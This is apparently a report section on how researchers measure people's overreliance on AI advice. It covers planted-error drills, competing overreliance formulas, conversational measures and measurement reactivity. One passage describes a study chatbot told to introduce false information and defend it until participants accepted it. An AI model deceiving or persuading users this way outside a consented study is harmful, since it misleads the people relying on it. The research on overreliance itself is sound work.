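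Researchers who give people deliberately wrong advice need errors that don't look planted. Airports have faced the same problem for years. Many use threat image projection, software that adds X-ray images of guns or bombs to images of passengers' luggage to see whether security staff notice. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. About a third looked wrong in some way, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. These flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

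Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without being good at finding real weapons, and so avoid the retraining that many airports require after low scores. Planted AI errors could also have telltale signs. In their hidden instruction, Hunter and colleagues asked for "a very short explanation", so a doctor used to longer answers might learn to distrust the short ones but still accept long answers that were wrong.

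Airport software tells screeners immediately when they have found a fake weapon. A drill that plants errors in an AI's advice needs to do the same, because a doctor who catches an error and never learns that it was planted will think the AI is worse than it is.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors affect people's willingness to use an AI. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on tasks that paid 50 cents for a correct result. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to test people with errors on easy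 tasks. Testing people on one email in a thousand would have a small effect, but testing them every few questions could make them reject good advice.

Hunter and colleagues want the timing of drills to be a surprise, but they worry that staff who expect tricks will become anxious or switch to AI tools that their employer can't monitor. They recommend a discussion after each drill to explain its purpose and stress that the AI is often right.

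*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that people assigned to review AI decisions are really reviewing them.

### Whether drills make people more careful

Swaroop and colleagues used probes to measure overreliance but did not test whether the probes reduced it. Hunter and colleagues hope that drills followed by warnings will reduce it, but they report no results. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback.

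Drills that give people deliberately wrong advice have been compared to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff, whose record is not encouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training people at the moment they fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more likely to fall for the next one. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports that, among other studies, some found that such training lowered the failure rate, some that it made no difference and some that it raised the rate.

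Companies can't easily settle the matter from their own records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) explains that a list of repeat clickers mixes people who are always easy to fool with people whose behaviour has changed, and that the people who fail a test are also the ones who get the training. A hospital that sent doctors on a course after they failed a drill would have the same problem. Some of them would do better next time even without the course, because they had just been unlucky the first time.

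Tests of visual search are more encouraging. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters. People tend to miss things that seldom appear, and they might miss a good AI's rare mistakes in the same way. In one experiment with 81 students, the researchers added probe trials that always contained a target, which was the same letter in 80% of them. Students then found that letter in 78.9% of the ordinary trials where it appeared, up from 70.5%. The probes helped even when students got no feedback on them.

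For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% was not significant. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the probes. Checking an AI's advice is a different task, but drills could have a similar side effect. If a hospital planted only wrong doses in the AI's advice, its doctors might learn to check every dose but still miss a wrong diagnosis.

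## Calculating overreliance in different ways from the same decisions

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice and record who accepts them. They can calculate a rate of overreliance from these records in several ways, so two teams with records of the same decisions could report different rates. In a review published in April 2026, Raees and Papangelis found no agreed method across 22 studies. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view of appropriate reliance, ten took the appropriateness view, and two took the dominance view.

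### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

In a decide-first protocol, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table gives the label for each combination under the three views.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
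| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
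| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Researchers who take the traditional view ignore the person's first answer. If the advice and the final answer are both wrong, they call it overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They count only the four cases in which only the person or only the AI was right at first, because initial agreement doesn't show whether the AI had any influence. They also see an ethical difference between wrong advice that makes someone abandon a correct answer and wrong advice that matches a mistake the person would have made anyway.

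The dominance view is about whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Under this view, "overreliance" means any move to the AI's answer, including from a wrong answer to a right one. In the dermatology study at the start of this report, physicians switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one 110 times. These switches are appropriate reliance under the traditional view but beneficial overreliance under the dominance view. A reader who sees only the word "overreliance" in an abstract could think the switches made the decisions worse.

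When a question has more than two options, the table also puts people who reject the AI's wrong answer but pick a different wrong one in the same row as people who accept the AI's. In the meal-substitution experiment, people given ordinary explanations accepted 64% of the AI's wrong ingredients and chose another wrong ingredient 27% of the time. Going strictly by the table's labels, their overreliance rate would be 91%.

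### Two groups with the same 50%

Suppose 40 people, in two groups of 20, each answer a yes/no question alone, see wrong advice, and can then change their answer. In Group A, 6 people start wrong and stay wrong, 4 start right but switch to the wrong answer, and 10 start right and stay right. In Group B, 2 stay wrong, 8 switch from right to wrong, and 10 stay right.

Ten of the 20 people in each group ended up with the AI's wrong answer, so the simple overreliance rate is 50% in both. But in Group A, 14 people disagreed with the AI at first, and 4 of them (29%) switched to its answer. In Group B, 18 people disagreed at first, and 8 of them (44%) switched.

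The other common measures also depend on how people respond to correct advice, so suppose everyone answers a second question on which the AI is right. In each group, 14 people are right throughout, 4 switch from wrong to right, and 2 stay wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all final answers | 28/40 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 28/40 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% |
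| Simple overreliance rate | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 8/20 = 40% | 12/24 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches from wrong to right ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 4/6 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 10/14 = 71% | 10/18 = 56% |
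| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers ÷ all initial disagreements | 14/20 = 70% | 14/24 = 58% |

The first three measures show no difference between the groups, but relative self-reliance differs clearly. Subtracting each group's relative self-reliance from 100% gives the 29% and 44% above.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 used final accuracy, the most common measure, although it doesn't separate overreliance from underreliance. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Relative AI reliance was reported in ten studies, relative self-reliance in nine, the agreement fraction and the switch rate in eight each, and accuracy after an initial disagreement in five.

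Which group relied too much depends on what we want to know. A hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's errors will reach patients should use the simple rate, since an error harms patients equally whether or not the doctor would have made it alone. If we want to know how much damage the advice does, Group B did worse, because it lost eight right answers to wrong advice and Group A lost four.

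The relative measures also have problems. Relative self-reliance counts only the people who were right at first, so each group is judged on a different set of people. Four more people were right at first in Group B than in Group A. If those four had guessed, and all of them gave in to the AI, the other 14 would have given in four times, as in Group A. Group B's 44% would then reflect lucky guesses rather than a greater willingness to defer.

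Counting only disagreements also leaves out any harm the AI does by agreeing. Some of the six people in Group A who were wrong from the start might have reconsidered if the AI hadn't confirmed their mistake. The relative measures also need many decisions. Physicians in the dermatology study had a relative AI reliance of 64% (110 of 171) and a relative self-reliance of 65%, but the second figure comes from only 48 cases. Both measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and asking them to do so may change how much they rely on it.

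Researchers who take the dominance view report odds ratios instead of proportions, as Casolin and colleagues explain. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. One possible ratio divides the odds of being right after the wrong advice by the odds before it. In Group A the odds fell from 14/6 to 10/10, a ratio of 0.43. In Group B they fell from 18/2 to 10/10, a ratio of 0.11. The groups look much further apart on this scale than they do as proportions (71% and 56%).

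Even the review contains two definitions of overreliance. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with the AI, including when the AI was right. That gives 4 out of 20 (20%) for Group A and 8 out of 24 (33%) for Group B. Adding questions that the AI gets right and people get wrong can therefore lower a study's overreliance rate even if nobody gets better at resisting bad advice.

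Two other formulas in the appendix contain mistakes. The one for relative self-reliance has the same numerator and denominator, so everybody would score 100%. The one for weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a numerical estimate, is inverted, so someone who moves halfway scores 2 instead of 0.5. The original papers are a better source for these formulas.

The review also reports that, among studies that tried to improve appropriate reliance, seven found a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. Differences in what the studies tried, and on whom, could explain much of this disagreement, but so could differences in how they calculated reliance. Researchers could largely remove the second source of confusion by publishing how many decisions fell into each of the eight combinations and how often the final answer matched the AI's. Readers could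 then calculate whichever rate they needed.

### Combining the two kinds of error

Schemmer and colleagues recommend reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance as a pair. They tested these measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the people saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw which words had influenced it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time so that there would be enough wrong advice.

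With the highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, but this drop was not significant. Average trust ratings were almost identical (4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them), so a researcher who had only asked about trust would have missed the improvement in the use of good advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' data can't rule out that people simply followed the AI more often. They reject this explanation because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But the published test statistics imply a margin of error of about eight points on the change in relative self-reliance, so the true fall could have been as large as the nine-point rise in relative AI reliance.

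They also give a stricter, all-or-nothing definition, under which people rely appropriately only if they do better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. In the same experiment, the highlights produced an improvement by the first definition but failed to meet the second, because people's final accuracy (56%) was not significantly higher than their accuracy before seeing the advice (54%).

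Merging both kinds of error into one score loses more information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that combined several kinds of data, explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the difference was not significant. According to the paper, the higher score isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

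### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong answers

All these formulas judge a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leads to contradictions. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions, and a person accepts 85 of the right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. The person gets 86 right but would have gotten 90 by accepting everything, which suggests that they relied on the AI too little. Yet 9 of their 14 errors came from accepting wrong advice, so by the usual definition their main problem is overreliance.

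Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the person's own answer and the AI's, knows how likely each is to be right given the available information, and has to choose between them. A person's reliance level is how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They overrely if this level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrely if it is lower. Under this definition, overreliance describes someone's overall behaviour, so accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove it.

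For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 photographs, again with two possible answers. On the 50 clear photographs, the AI is right 90% of the time. On the 50 blurred ones, it is right 30% of the time and the person 70%. The calculation uses four scores:

- **The baseline** is the better of always following the AI and always ignoring it. Always following it gives 60 right answers (45 on clear photographs and 15 on blurred ones), and always ignoring it gives 40, so the baseline is 60.
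- **The benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the AI on clear photographs and the person on blurred ones gives 45 + 35 = 80.
- **The person's actual score** depends on which advice they accept. If they follow the AI on 40 clear photographs and 30 blurred ones, they can expect 60 right answers.
- **The best score at the person's own reliance level** is what they could have got by accepting the same amount of advice, 70 answers, in the best places. Following the AI on all 50 clear photographs and only 20 blurred ones gives 72.

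The person has fallen 20 short of the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into two parts:

**reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)**

**discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)**

The reliance loss here is (80 − 72) ÷ 20, or 40%, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 60) ÷ 20, or 60%. This person relies on the AI too often, on 70% of disagreements instead of 50%, but more of the loss comes from accepting advice on the wrong photographs.

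The simple overreliance rate in this example is 63%, because the person accepts about 25 of the 40 wrong answers. But even the ideal decision-maker would accept 5 of the 40, since nothing about the clear photographs shows which of the AI's answers are wrong. A person may therefore be unable to reach a simple rate of zero without also rejecting correct answers.

Measuring losses in points, money or harm also shows when overreliance hardly matters. If a person and an AI are equally bad at a task, any level of reliance gives about the same result.

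Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to overrely. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

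Using general trust ratings against overreliance could at best help with the reliance loss, by showing whether people follow the AI too much or too little overall. The ratings don't show which answers people accept, and in this experiment people lost almost all their points by misjudging which ones to accept. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

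In another experiment where people judged hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. Guo and colleagues consider this design poorly suited to finding out whether people and AI can do better together. A researcher could detect this problem from people's unaided answers before testing any explanations.

Estimating how well an ideal decision-maker would do is the hard part. The chances are known in my invented example, but when every case is a different text, nobody can say how often the AI is right on cases like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded answers as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which they acknowledge sets the benchmark too high. Doing so also brings back some of the hindsight they had criticised in the usual definition, and counts some bad luck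 as failure to discriminate. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method that grouped similar cases.

The framework also assumes that people end up with either their own answer or the AI's. Guo and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for numerical estimates, where people often choose a number between the two.

### Conversations without a single answer to accept

These formulas are even harder to apply to conversations with a chatbot. A user may ask ten questions, argue with some of the replies, and write a report that mixes the AI's sentences with their own. There may be no first answer to compare with and no single piece of advice to accept. Raees and Papangelis call suitable measures for such systems highly underexplored.

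*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper discussed earlier, proposes several replacements. Researchers could measure how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, how similar the two are in meaning, or how much each turn of the conversation influences what the person does next. They could also record whether people open the sources or check claims in other ways.

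The first of these could use edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. This measures reliance but not overreliance, because the number of edits doesn't show whether the important errors were corrected. A doctor could rewrite half of an AI-drafted email and still leave in a dose that is ten times too high, or could correct the dose by deleting a single zero.

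Records of whether people checked the AI's answers can identify someone who accepts every answer unread and has so far been lucky. Every formula based on right and wrong answers would miss this person. But the records can also flag someone who accepts a correct answer without checking it, who hasn't overrelied in the usual sense and may have had good reason to save the time.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging advice that has no right answer by its outcome, and they define overreliance and underreliance on that basis. Overreliance would mean relying on the AI and not achieving the desired outcome, while underreliance would mean not relying on it and not achieving the outcome, when only relying on it would have worked. Only the definition of underreliance depends on what would have happened otherwise, so someone who follows good advice and fails at a nearly impossible task counts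 as overreliant. The definition of overreliance would be fairer if it also required that the person would have done better without the AI, but researchers would then need a comparison group without AI.

The paper also counts reports of overreliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents. Here it defines overreliance in yet another way, as relying on an AI without adequate checking, supervision or critical evaluation. Three language models sorted the incidents.

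By planting errors, researchers can still judge right and wrong in an open-ended task. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give false information and defend it. The chatbot was told to introduce 11 errors when people summarised a scientific article and 20 when they planned a trip to Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of these errors that remained in the final text.

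This is close to the simple overreliance rate, but it divides by the number of errors available rather than the number each person considered using. Suppose one traveller puts four false suggestions in a short plan without checking any, and another considers ten, catches five and keeps five. The first scores 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the second scores 5 out of 20, or 25%, although only the second checked anything. Dividing by the number of errors each person saw would be fairer, and researchers could get that number from the chat records.

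In the third task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. Liu and colleagues compared each person's score with and without the chatbot, then rescaled the differences so that the most and least affected participants marked the ends of the scale. A score in the middle is therefore relative to the other participants and can't be compared with a score from another study.

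Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of overreliance in people's clicks, scrolling and typing. In the trip-planning task, people who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer typically did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Those who kept fewer errors also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot.

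Some people with high overreliance paused, doubted the answer and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then accepted what it told them. One participant explained the disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Counting every logged follow-up question as a check would have made these people look careful.

Such signs could one day warn people of overreliance while they are still working, without anyone having to know the right answer, but for now they are only correlations. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. Some of the patterns could also be due to chance, since they sorted the recordings into 154 clusters and found markedly high or low overreliance in 18 of them.

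For moral and personal questions, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures which AI adviser people choose rather than whether they accept advice. The advisers differ in whether they share the person's decision and whether they share the values behind it. This can show whether people prefer advisers who agree with them, but choosing such an adviser is overreliance only if it leaves the person worse off.

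Companies need to measure overreliance before researchers agree on a formula. Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025), in *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, ask product teams at Microsoft to work out what overreliance would look like in their own product, and give them questions for testing it with users. A coding assistant team might look for security flaws left in accepted code, while a travel planner team might look for false prices left in a booking. Either team could use its rate to compare versions of its own product, but the two rates would not show which product's users overrelied more.

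## How the act of measuring changes reliance

Measuring people can change their behaviour, their emotions or what they report about themselves. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) call this measurement reactivity in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*. For example, people who can read a pedometer's step count tend to walk more. Whichever formula researchers use to measure reliance, they usually assume that people would have made the same decisions if nobody had measured them. If measurement reactivity occurs in studies of AI advice, measuring people could unintentionally reduce their overreliance.

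Trust questionnaires are most like the questions used to study the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour makes them more likely to do it. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an average effect of only 0.06. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise that share to about 60%, and an effect of 0.06 would raise it to between 52% and 53%.

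Even the smaller figure may be too high, because Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias. The six preregistered trials had an average effect of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the other 37 averaged 0.09. These results give little reason to expect a questionnaire about trust to change how people use an AI weeks later. But in most studies of reliance, researchers ask the questions during the session, often between decisions.

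### Confidence ratings during a task

In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) review what happens when people rate their own thinking while they work. In one of their experiments, students who rated their confidence after every puzzle in a reasoning test solved more puzzles than students who gave no ratings. In another, with older adults, the ratings helped people who already believed they were good at reasoning and hurt those who didn't, even after allowing for differences in ability. Other researchers found no effect with general-knowledge questions.

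The wording of a confidence question seems to matter more than the introspection it prompts. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) asked some people how confident they were that two squares were the same colour. Their performance also changed, even though the question was irrelevant to the task. Rewording the question to leave out "confident" removed the effect.

In eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered questions about their confidence. The reasoning tests included no AI, so they don't show that such questions affect reliance. But if a confidence question reminds unsure people of their doubts, it might make them more willing to defer to an AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. Some of the overreliance in such a study would then come from the questionnaire. Removing the word "confident" would be an easy precaution.

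Double and Birney also found that people who had rated every answer were worse at estimating their overall performance afterwards. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people to do both, such as Fernandes and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users.

### Thinking aloud about plates of food

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that they had caused such a reaction. After their online experiments on the fat content of food, they had 11 people do the decision task in a laboratory while saying what they were thinking. They expected the same preferences as in the online decision task, where 63% had favoured the ingredient lists. Instead, eight of the 11 preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, much like the people online who had only predicted the AI's answers.

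Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to think aloud made people consider the explanations more carefully. If so, thinking aloud works as cognitive forcing, much as the proxy task does.

Eleven people are too few to establish this, since eight out of 11 is compatible with a true preference for examples anywhere between about 39% and 94%. Chance is not a very good explanation for the contrast with the online task, since by a rough calculation two groups with the same underlying preference would differ this much in this direction only about 3% of the time. But the people in the laboratory were mostly graduate students aged 23 to 29, recruited through mailing lists, while the online participants were Mechanical Turk workers. No group did the task silently in the laboratory, so the difference could come from the people, the setting or the talking.

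Research on thinking aloud gives some reason to doubt the suggestion. Double and Birney describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who only voiced their thoughts performed no differently, on average, from people who worked in silence. Performance improved when researchers asked people to explain their thinking. The food study asked participants only to voice their thoughts, although someone talking to a researcher about an AI's explanation may easily start justifying their choices. The meta-analysis also concerned performance, whereas the surprising result in the food study was about preferences.

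Talking did not seem to make people more careful about wrong advice. Many of the 11 laboratory participants said that errors were easier to spot with the examples, yet they agreed with more wrong recommendations when these came with examples than when they came with ingredient lists. Online, people had accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the examples. The paper gives no counts for the laboratory, so the comparison there is only an impression.

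### With and without a trust rating

In an appendix to *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason test whether asking about trust changes reliance by comparing people who rated their trust in the AI after every science question with people who never did. Those who gave ratings accepted 34.8% of the wrong advice they had initially disagreed with, compared with 37.2% for those who didn't. They also rejected slightly less of the right advice (40.7% vs. 42.0%), and their final accuracy was higher (61.9% vs. 60.2%).

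All three differences favour asking for ratings, but they are tiny. The appendix gives neither the group sizes nor a significance test. If each group had 30 people, like the study's other science-question groups, each overreliance rate would come from about 180 decisions. The margin of error on the difference would then be at least ten percentage points, so the effect of asking could be anywhere from a 12-point drop in overreliance to a seven-point rise. A comparison of that size can rule out that asking halves overreliance, but not that it cuts overreliance by a quarter.

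The comparison was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from the trust ratings. Everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the interface made them wait ten seconds before they could choose that first answer. People who have already had to stop and think may gain little from another prompt to do so, which French and colleagues would call a ceiling effect. The researchers wanted to know whether the ratings had distorted their own experiment, and the results in the appendix are somewhat reassuring. The experiment did not test whether a trust question would make people more careful with a chatbot that answers immediately.

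### The first answer as a safeguard

French and colleagues advise researchers not to measure people with something that closely resembles the treatment they are testing. Studies of AI advice routinely do so by making people answer before they see the advice, which is also one of the forcing designs that, taken together, reduced overreliance in the meal-substitution experiment. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this decide-first protocol, mostly because several common formulas need a first answer. Four showed the advice immediately, so at least two used both procedures.

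In their theory of reliance, Guo and colleagues assume that people form their own prediction and also consult the AI. They see this as an advantage because it prevents people from anchoring on the AI's recommendation alone. (Anchoring means giving too much weight to whatever one sees first.) The assumption makes the mathematics possible, but it excludes people who read the AI's answer and move on without forming their own. Most AI products allow this, so studies that have people decide before seeing the AI's answer may understate how much people overrely on those products.

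The size of the understatement depends on how much answering first changes reliance, and the evidence is mixed. In Green and Chen (2019), *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, people predicted reoffending and loan defaults with the help of a statistical risk assessment. They did best when they had to make their own prediction before seeing the assessment. Buçinca and colleagues cite this as evidence for cognitive forcing, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, describe the gains as marginal. They also mention an earlier experiment with a similar set-up that found no anchoring and no difference in performance.

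Their own study compared the two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists, who reported which of 33 possible findings each of 40 dog X-rays showed. Some saw the AI's conclusions with the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The researchers deliberately included many images on which experts had disagreed. They counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it.

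Radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often than those who saw it at once, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it. Those who saw the advice at once made only slightly better diagnoses, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

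Answering first therefore reduced overreliance here but increased underreliance. It may have made the radiologists think, or it may just have committed them to an answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision. Radiologists who had answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed with them, which looks more like commitment than reflection. They rated the AI as less useful, though they spent no more time on each case.

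Nineteen people split between two procedures is a small sample, but other studies also suggest that forming an opinion early limits an AI's influence. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they were read first, and much less when people had already formed an opinion from customers' reviews. If so, giving people time with the material before the AI appears may weaken the influence of its advice, even in studies that don't ask for a first answer.

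Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may not protect people from overreliance if the AI then argues against their choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people made a decision and then read why their choice was worse than the AI's. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people who got ordinary one-sided explanations. The paper suggests that explanations aimed at a person's own answer are persuasive enough to cancel some of the benefit of answering first. If so, a study that has people decide first might understate overreliance very little when the chatbot disputes their reasoning.

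Asking people to answer before they see the model may change which design looks safer. In the apartment-price experiments, the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared in the one experiment where everybody set a price first. Comparing separate experiments can't establish that this first answer was the cause. If it was, a developer who tested both versions this way would have seen no reason to choose between them, although the clear model would mislead people more in ordinary use.

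### Long series of decisions

Long runs of repetitive tasks could also raise measured overreliance. Participants often make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, and tired or bored people may start accepting whatever the AI suggests. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session. The others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent by WhatsApp. Half of the conditions also included explanations.

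Over the single session, overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to the fitted trend, while people spent less and less time on each biography. Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. It also rose in the short sessions with explanations, and fell slightly in those without them. One analysis found significantly more overreliance in the short sessions, by about 11 percentage points at the start. However, that analysis treated each block's average as a separate observation, although the same people produced all ten averages. When Zhang and colleagues compared individual participants instead, the difference wasn't significant.

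The short sessions may not have been restful. Participants complained about the number of sessions, and the researchers suspect that many participants worked on their phones. People may also come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, however the work is spaced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether long experiments cause overreliance or merely record overreliance that also happens in ordinary use. Other researchers could easily check for fatigue by placing errors evenly through a session, as this study did, and reporting the overreliance rate separately for early and late errors. If the early rate is already high, fatigue can't be the main cause.

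### A control group for measurement

Giving every group the same questions is good practice, but the questions can still change how people rely on the AI. If they make everyone more careful, all the measured rates of overreliance will be too low. A new safeguard may also look useless because the control group has already received something similar. For example, Srinivasan and Thomason's ten-second pause might have a larger or smaller benefit in a system that doesn't ask for a first answer.

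French and colleagues describe a remedy called the Solomon four-group design, in which researchers randomise both the treatment and the measurement that comes before it. For AI advice, everyone would see the same cases with the same planted errors. Half would simply see the advice and decide. The other half would also give a first answer and rate their trust. Within each half, some people would get the safeguard and some wouldn't. The results might look like these invented overreliance rates:

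| | No pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 60% | 45% |
| First answer and trust rating as well | 48% | 44% |

Measuring alone lowers overreliance by 12 points in this example. The pause lowers it by 15 points among people who give only a final answer, but by 4 points among people who have already had to answer and rate their trust. Researchers who measured everyone would find only the 4-point reduction and might abandon a useful safeguard.

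Researchers would have to compare the four groups on the simple overreliance rate, the only measure that works for all of them. A fifth group without AI would show how many of the same mistakes people make unaided. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the first answer from that of the trust rating, since the evidence for an effect is much stronger for the first answer.

Detecting that a safeguard works better in one half of the study than in the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size, so French and colleagues recommend the full design only where there is good reason to expect a serious bias. A simpler option is to ask only a random subset of participants the trust questions and record just the final decisions of the rest. In a workplace, final decisions are often already on file, so a hospital could compare doctors who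 must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's with doctors who don't, without asking the second group anything.
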